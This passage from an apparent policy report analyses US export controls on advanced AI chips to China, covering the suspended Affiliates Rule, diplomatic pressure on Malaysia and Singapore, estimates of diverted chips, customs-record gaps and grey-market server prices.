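The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend each Entity List entry to any company in which listed parties own 50% or more. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains that BIS would add together the shares of listed owners, so the rule would cover a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. An exporter that could not find out who owned a buyer would have to apply for a licence.

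The rule was in force for six weeks. China responded in October 2025 with broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons, and both governments then suspended their measures under a trade truce. A Federal Register (2025) notice set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026. After the two countries extended the truce, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) reports. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) adds that BIS can bring the rule back without further notice.

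The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because any company with a Chinese parent already needs a licence for advanced chips. It leaves a wider gap for listed companies based elsewhere. If Megaspeed set up a new subsidiary in a country with no licence requirement of its own, the listing would not automatically cover it.

Uncertainty about whether the rule will return also gives exporters less reason to prepare for it. Suppose ownership checks would cost an exporter $500,000 and save it an average of $2 million in fines if the rule returned. The checks are worth buying only if the exporter thinks the rule has at least a 25% chance of returning. Each extension of the suspension gives managers another reason to wait.

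Suppliers have also seen Washington soften other restrictions. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that BIS replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200. In November President Trump suggested that Nvidia might be able to sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he told reporters on his way to meet Xi Jinping, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

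Yet his administration announced the remote-access rule three days before that meeting and put Megaspeed on the Entity List four days after it. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule. But later in November, Beijing extended its suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, according to Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief*. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who thinks Beijing has good reason to preserve its relationship with Trump and avoid a new round of controls. The threat of Chinese retaliation does not always stop Washington from acting, so a supplier can't safely assume that the next round of talks will remove every new penalty.

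Trade talks probably weaken the threat of new listings more than the threat of prosecution, because a later change in the rules does not excuse earlier smuggling. But the quick end to ZTE's trade ban shows that governments can also bargain over a penalty on a single company. China has its own list of foreign companies to punish, and *China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma, 2026) reports that China extended its suspension of measures against 11 American firms on that list. A large company that expects such bargains may spend money lobbying its government instead of checking its customers.

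### Whether pressure on governments works

Srivastava argued in 2005 that pressure on governments would achieve more than sanctions on their companies. Taiwan fits this view fairly well, because it moved towards tougher sentences after a tariff agreement with Washington. The August indictments are weaker evidence, because forgery and breach of trust were already crimes. Malaysia introduced its permits less than two weeks after reports that Washington planned to restrict its chip supplies. Singapore is harder to explain this way, because it charged the three men before Washington announced its April 2025 tariffs, and Singaporean officials attributed the investigation to an anonymous tip.

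Pressure on governments can put far more money at risk than a fine. Malaysia's $95 billion of approved data-centre investment depends largely on American chips, and the shares of two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20% the day after BIS announced the November rule. A government with that much at stake has a strong reason to arrest smugglers. In the rule, BIS also warns that Washington may restrict imports or add names to the Entity List where countries tolerate evasion.

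But the same rule placed licence requirements on Singapore and Malaysia after both had taken action against diversion. Miller's objection to permanent sanctions on weapons programmes applies here too, because governments have less reason to cooperate if they face the same restrictions either way. The rule does offer them some prospect of better treatment, since BIS will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement when it reviews licence applications for the five countries. The United Arab Emirates already has better terms, as BIS presumes that it will approve most applications for chips going there, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

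Bargaining with China has produced much less help with enforcement. Crowell & Moring describe a truce in which the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earths, not for Chinese action against chip smugglers. China also has less reason to help than it had over NORINCO's sales to Iran, because its own companies need the chips.

Washington has more to offer the countries through which the chips pass. It could, for example, promise faster licences to a country that inspects a certain number of data centres each year and prosecutes the diversions it finds. Singapore would probably also ask Washington to answer its requests for evidence, which would be easier than granting faster licences.

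## Whether chip diversion has fallen as penalties rose

Judging whether penalties have reduced diversion requires some idea of how much diversion there is. Researchers can't count diverted chips directly, so they estimate the total from known cases, sellers who advertise in China, or gaps between two countries' customs records. Their estimates show diversion rising steeply from 2024 to 2025, but they stop before US prosecutors brought their largest chip case in March 2026. The evidence since then consists of prices, seizures and traders' remarks, with no estimate of the total.

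### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimates the amount of chip smuggling into China in two ways, because a smuggled chip must first be diverted from the legal supply chain and then be sold in China.

Epoch AI bases one calculation on a list of twelve alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts this total because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. For Megaspeed, it counts between zero and 50,000 chips. The upper figure is the difference between the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI then divides the result by the detection rate to account for undiscovered diversions.

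In a simplified version of the calculation, the total depends heavily on the share of diversion that comes to light. The middle of each range gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and a 20% discount for inaccurate reports lowers this to 150,000. If a quarter of all diversion comes to light, the true total is 600,000, compared with a median of 530,000 in Epoch AI's full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each range. If only a tenth comes to light, the total is 1.5 million, and if four-fifths does, it is 190,000.

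Epoch AI based its detection rate on research into other offences, which suggests about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The true rate for chip diversion could be lower than for tax evasion, because a tax office has a list of taxpayers and reports from their employers, while BIS has no list of chip brokers. It could also be higher, because $2.5 billion of servers is harder to hide than an undeclared fee. Epoch AI gives the top of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

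The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Near the middle of those ranges, 75 sellers would sell 1,560 chips each, or 117,000 in total. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes sellers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to 143,000. The seller numbers rest partly on newspaper investigations from the summer of 2024. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Fewer reporters counted sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI used a wider range for that year, 20 to 200. That range is too wide to tell whether the first arrests drove sellers out.

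The seller calculation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Combining the two calculations gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. The combined range is narrower than either calculation's own because averaging a random draw from each cancels out some of the extremes. The narrower range is reasonable only if the errors in the two calculations are unrelated, but both rely on some of the same press reports.

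### Estimates that share their ingredients

Grunewald and Fist estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, eleven times the median of 12,500 in their forecast from the year before. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adopts their figure and adds its own simulation for 2025.

The table gives each estimate in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges, using Epoch AI's conversions.

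| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's total is larger than the sum of the first two rows because ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips as one H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI assumes about a third were older, weaker A100s.

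The three estimates do not independently confirm each other. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI took the seller numbers for 2024 and most of the sales volumes from the same source.

Estimates of smuggling can also rise because of enforcement. The Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's median estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, although the actual number had not changed. More prosecutions will therefore tend to push up the estimates for earlier years, even if they are discouraging smugglers today.

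### A gap in the customs records

Customs records provide a way to check for diversion without relying on arrests. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to misdescribe the goods when they leave Malaysia, but less reason to do so when they arrive in China, where, according to Tom's Hardware, anyone can trade the chips after paying the taxes.

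At mid-2025 Chinese prices, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 7,000 servers with eight B200 chips each, or about 140,000 H100-equivalents. Alternatively, it would buy 64,000 H100s at $50,000 each. On these estimates, the Malaysian route would account for a tenth to a fifth of Epoch AI's median total, which is plausible for one country among several.

Some of the gap may have innocent causes. Malaysia may list a shipment as going to Hong Kong while China lists the same goods as coming from Malaysia. Customs categories are also broad. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier. That category includes machines for Malaysia's own data centres as well as any that smugglers later sent elsewhere.

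Records that name the chips cover far less of the trade. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That total is less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap.

### Why the rise in 2025 does not settle the question

Diversion roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates, while BIS penalties rose even faster. The next table compares the two.

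| Year | Diversion (H100-equivalents) | BIS penalties | Main chip cases | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 159,000 | $16 million | None public | China could buy H20s legally |
| 2025 | 480,000 | $324 million | Singapore fraud charges (February), California charges (August), Operation Gatekeeper (December) | H20 ban, arrival of Blackwell chips |
| 2026 | No estimate yet | At least $290 million | Supermicro charges (March), Earthmade arrest (October), Megaspeed listing (November) | Licensed H200 sales, limits on renting chips abroad |

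Most of the punishment came after the smuggling, which is the main reason not to conclude that penalties failed. The largest corporate penalty of 2025 was against Cadence, which makes design software. According to Arnold & Porter, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December, so the announcement could have affected only the last three weeks of the period Epoch AI measured. A broker deciding whether to ship servers in the spring of 2025 had seen hardly anyone go to prison for it. Epoch AI's estimates are more useful as a baseline for judging the later prosecutions.

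The H20 ban also gave buyers a strong new reason to smuggle. Epoch AI estimates that China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s by April 2025, equal to about 220,000 H100s. After Washington cut off that supply, smugglers reportedly brought in more than $1 billion of other chips within three months. Black-market activity then fell after Nvidia announced that licences would resume. Changes in legal supply seem to have affected smuggling within weeks, without any change in penalties.

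Much of the rest of the increase in diverted computing power came from better chips. The average smuggled chip became about 80% more powerful as smugglers switched from H100s to Blackwells. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000.

Epoch AI also splits its totals into quarters, but those figures can't show whether smuggling slowed after a particular arrest. It divided the 2024 total among the quarters based on how many H100s Nvidia had produced one quarter earlier. Because the quarterly pattern comes from this assumption about supply, it would look the same even if an arrest had stopped half the brokers for a month.

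Future comparisons will also have to allow for late discoveries, because investigators have had longer to uncover the diversions of 2024 than those of 2025. A fairer test would compare the 2024 diversions made public by the end of 2025 with the 2025 diversions made public by the end of 2026. Even then, the number of known cases could rise while diversion fell, if BIS had more staff to find them.

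### The price of a server in 2026

Grey-market prices reflect changes in diversion sooner than court records do. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that by early December the price of a server with eight B300 chips had held at about 22 million yuan for several weeks, up from about 15 million a few months earlier.

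| Date | Chips | Price in China | Markup over the US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mostly H100 | Close to the US price | Small |
| July 2025 | Eight B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan | About 50% |
| Late 2025 | Eight B300 | 4 million yuan | About 14% |
| April 2026 | Eight B300 | 7 million yuan | About 80% |
| June 2026 | Eight B300 | Over 8 million yuan | 100–175% |
| December 2026 | Eight B300 | 22 million yuan | 150–290% |

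The recent markups are uncertain because reports differ on the server's US price. Thubron gives around $400,000, The Standard gives $550,000, and listings cited by the South China Morning Post range from $770,000 to $1.2 million. The Washington Post reported a markup of five or six times the US price, but the higher US prices would reduce that to between 2.5 and 4 times.

The table shows that in late 2025 brokers were selling the newest chips for only 14% more than an American buyer paid, although Epoch AI estimates that diversion was highest that year. The brokers can't have been charging much for the risk of prison. By April 2026, after the Supermicro charges, the markup was about six times as large.

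One supplier to Chinese data centres said there were fewer loopholes and the trade was becoming riskier for middlemen, according to Rambler's *Чипы Nvidia более чем вдвое подорожали на черном рынке Китая*, a Russian digest of a Financial Times report. This is some of the most direct evidence that enforcement has changed how brokers judge the risks, though a supplier explaining a price rise to a journalist has an obvious reason to mention risk.

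### What a markup can and cannot show

Brokers will charge more for the same server if they expect a greater chance of punishment, but also if there are more buyers than servers, even when they don't fear punishment. A price rise alone therefore doesn't show which of these caused it, or whether fewer chips are arriving.

Suppose Chinese buyers cut their purchases by about 5% for every 10% rise in price. The price of a B300 server rose by 75% between late 2025 and April 2026. If brokers' fear and costs caused the whole increase, buyers would have taken about 24% fewer servers. If the number of servers that buyers wanted at any given price had also doubled, they would have taken about 50% more than before the price rose. A doubling is quite possible, since three leading Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models grew as much as six- or sevenfold between December and the following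 February and March.

Rents help separate the effect of risk from that of scarcity. Someone who rents out a server that is already in China doesn't have to smuggle it again, so a higher rent mostly reflects scarcity. Freedom Bunker reports that B300 rents in China rose almost 10% in the weeks after mid-November, while American rents fell 7% from their October level. Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden* reports that renting was often cheaper in China than in the United States a few years ago, but often cost as much or more by mid-2026. So the shortage in China seems real, and worldwide demand doesn't fully explain it.

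The prices of older chips support the same conclusion. The price of a server with A100s tripled from about 200,000 yuan to 600,000 in roughly half a year. Buyers turned to these servers because they couldn't get anything better. Chinese companies could buy A100s legally until October 2022, so many of these machines have probably been in the country for years.

A shortage in China could still have causes other than prosecutions. Soha's *Chip AI vẫn tuồn vào Trung Quốc suốt nhiều năm*, a Vietnamese account of a Financial Times report from July 2026, says that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved Asian customers over the previous few months. More than half of its former Asian customers were left off the list, although they could reapply. Nvidia staff visited data centres, checked contracts and interviewed end users, with support from the Commerce Department. This vetting alone could have caused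 much of the shortage. Nvidia may also have acted because the Supermicro case had embarrassed it, in which case the prosecution would be partly responsible for the shortage.

China also restricted supply in May by banning imports of one of Nvidia's gaming chips. In November, limits on renting chips abroad led more buyers to return to the black market.

Asking prices are also a poor guide to actual sales. At American rental rates, the $3 million price of one server in China would cover about six years of continuous use, probably longer than the chips will be worth running. Few buyers would accept that if they had an alternative, and one Shenzhen reseller said that B300 servers had long been out of stock through his channels. If hardly anyone is buying at $3 million, the figure is weak evidence of what a typical broker earns.

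Rumours can also move prices. Mint's *Chinese traders stay confident of Nvidia GPU supply despite Jensen Huang scandal* reports that the price of Nvidia's flagship gaming card in Shenzhen fell from over 60,000 yuan to about 50,000 after Nvidia denied that it would slow production. Traders there dismissed the effect of tighter checks, citing earlier stockpiles and weak demand.

### Legal chips, rented chips and stolen chips

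Smuggling could also fall because Chinese companies have other ways to get computing power. The Insider reports that early in 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. If most are H200s, which count as about one H100-equivalent each, this is almost nine-tenths of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Once those chips are running, some buyers will no longer need a broker, regardless of how prosecutions of brokers turn out.

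Renting computing power abroad may have replaced even more smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents outside China, more than twice its estimate of smuggled computing power. Its estimate of remote access ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and much of it rests on guesses about individual data centres. A company that moved its work from smuggled servers to a data centre in Johor would have reduced diversion even if penalties had not deterred it.

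Some of the demand for diverted chips may now be met by theft. 24 Chasa's *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Post report, reports that cargo theft in California rose by 29% in 2026 to $356 million, mainly because of thefts of Nvidia AI hardware. According to the New York Post, China is the most likely destination. Fines for poor customer checks would do little to prevent these thefts, because thieves can take chips even from suppliers that check their customers carefully.

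The physical trade continues. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officers seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in October and 72 in June. The officers linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts but did not name the destination. Seizures could be rising because smugglers are sending more servers or because officers are inspecting more shipments.

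Epoch AI suggests that the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow of diverted chips. The midpoints of its ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed add up to about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of its estimated two-year total. Closing both routes would therefore cut the flow by about a quarter if nobody took over their customers. The reduction could be larger if the charges also deterred other suppliers.

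### A study that could isolate the effect

The obvious study would compare smuggling routes before and after a prosecution. Researchers could use monthly customs gaps for Malaysia and its neighbours to see whether Malaysia's gap shrank after a case there. They would have to separate the case's effect from that of other events, such as Malaysia's permit rule. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) reports that the rule took effect as soon as the government announced it in July 2025.

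Displacement could make a prosecution look much more effective than it was. Suppose diversion through Malaysia falls from $200 million a month to $80 million, while diversion through its neighbours rises from $100 million to $160 million because smugglers have moved there. A researcher who treated the neighbours as an unaffected comparison would conclude that the prosecution reduced diversion by $180 million a month, when the total fell by only $60 million.

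Comparing black-market prices across server brands would partly separate the effect of penalties from that of growing demand for chips. Black-market traders sold Supermicro, Dell and Asus machines in 2025, and a buyer who wants eight B300 chips has little reason to prefer one brand. If Supermicro servers became 20% more expensive than equivalent Dell ones after March 2026, growing demand for chips could not explain the difference. The comparison would miss any fear of penalties that affected all brokers equally. It would also need records of completed sales, because advertised prices may be false.

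With enough serial numbers from servers in China, researchers could count how many left the factory before a prosecution and how many left after it. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer who had received it in late 2025. Nvidia and the server makers would have to supply the matching sales records, which Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to share.

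The same data could replace the borrowed detection rate. Suppose inspectors find 2,000 servers missing from foreign data centres, and researchers separately collect the serial numbers of 500 smuggled servers in China. If 50 of those 500 are on the inspectors' list, the inspectors have found about 10% of the diverted servers, so the total is about 20,000. Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. It works only if being on one list doesn't make a server more or less likely to be on the other, and researchers are unlikely to get serial numbers from a military laboratory. But if the resulting bias stayed about the same from year to year, researchers could still tell whether diversion was rising or falling.
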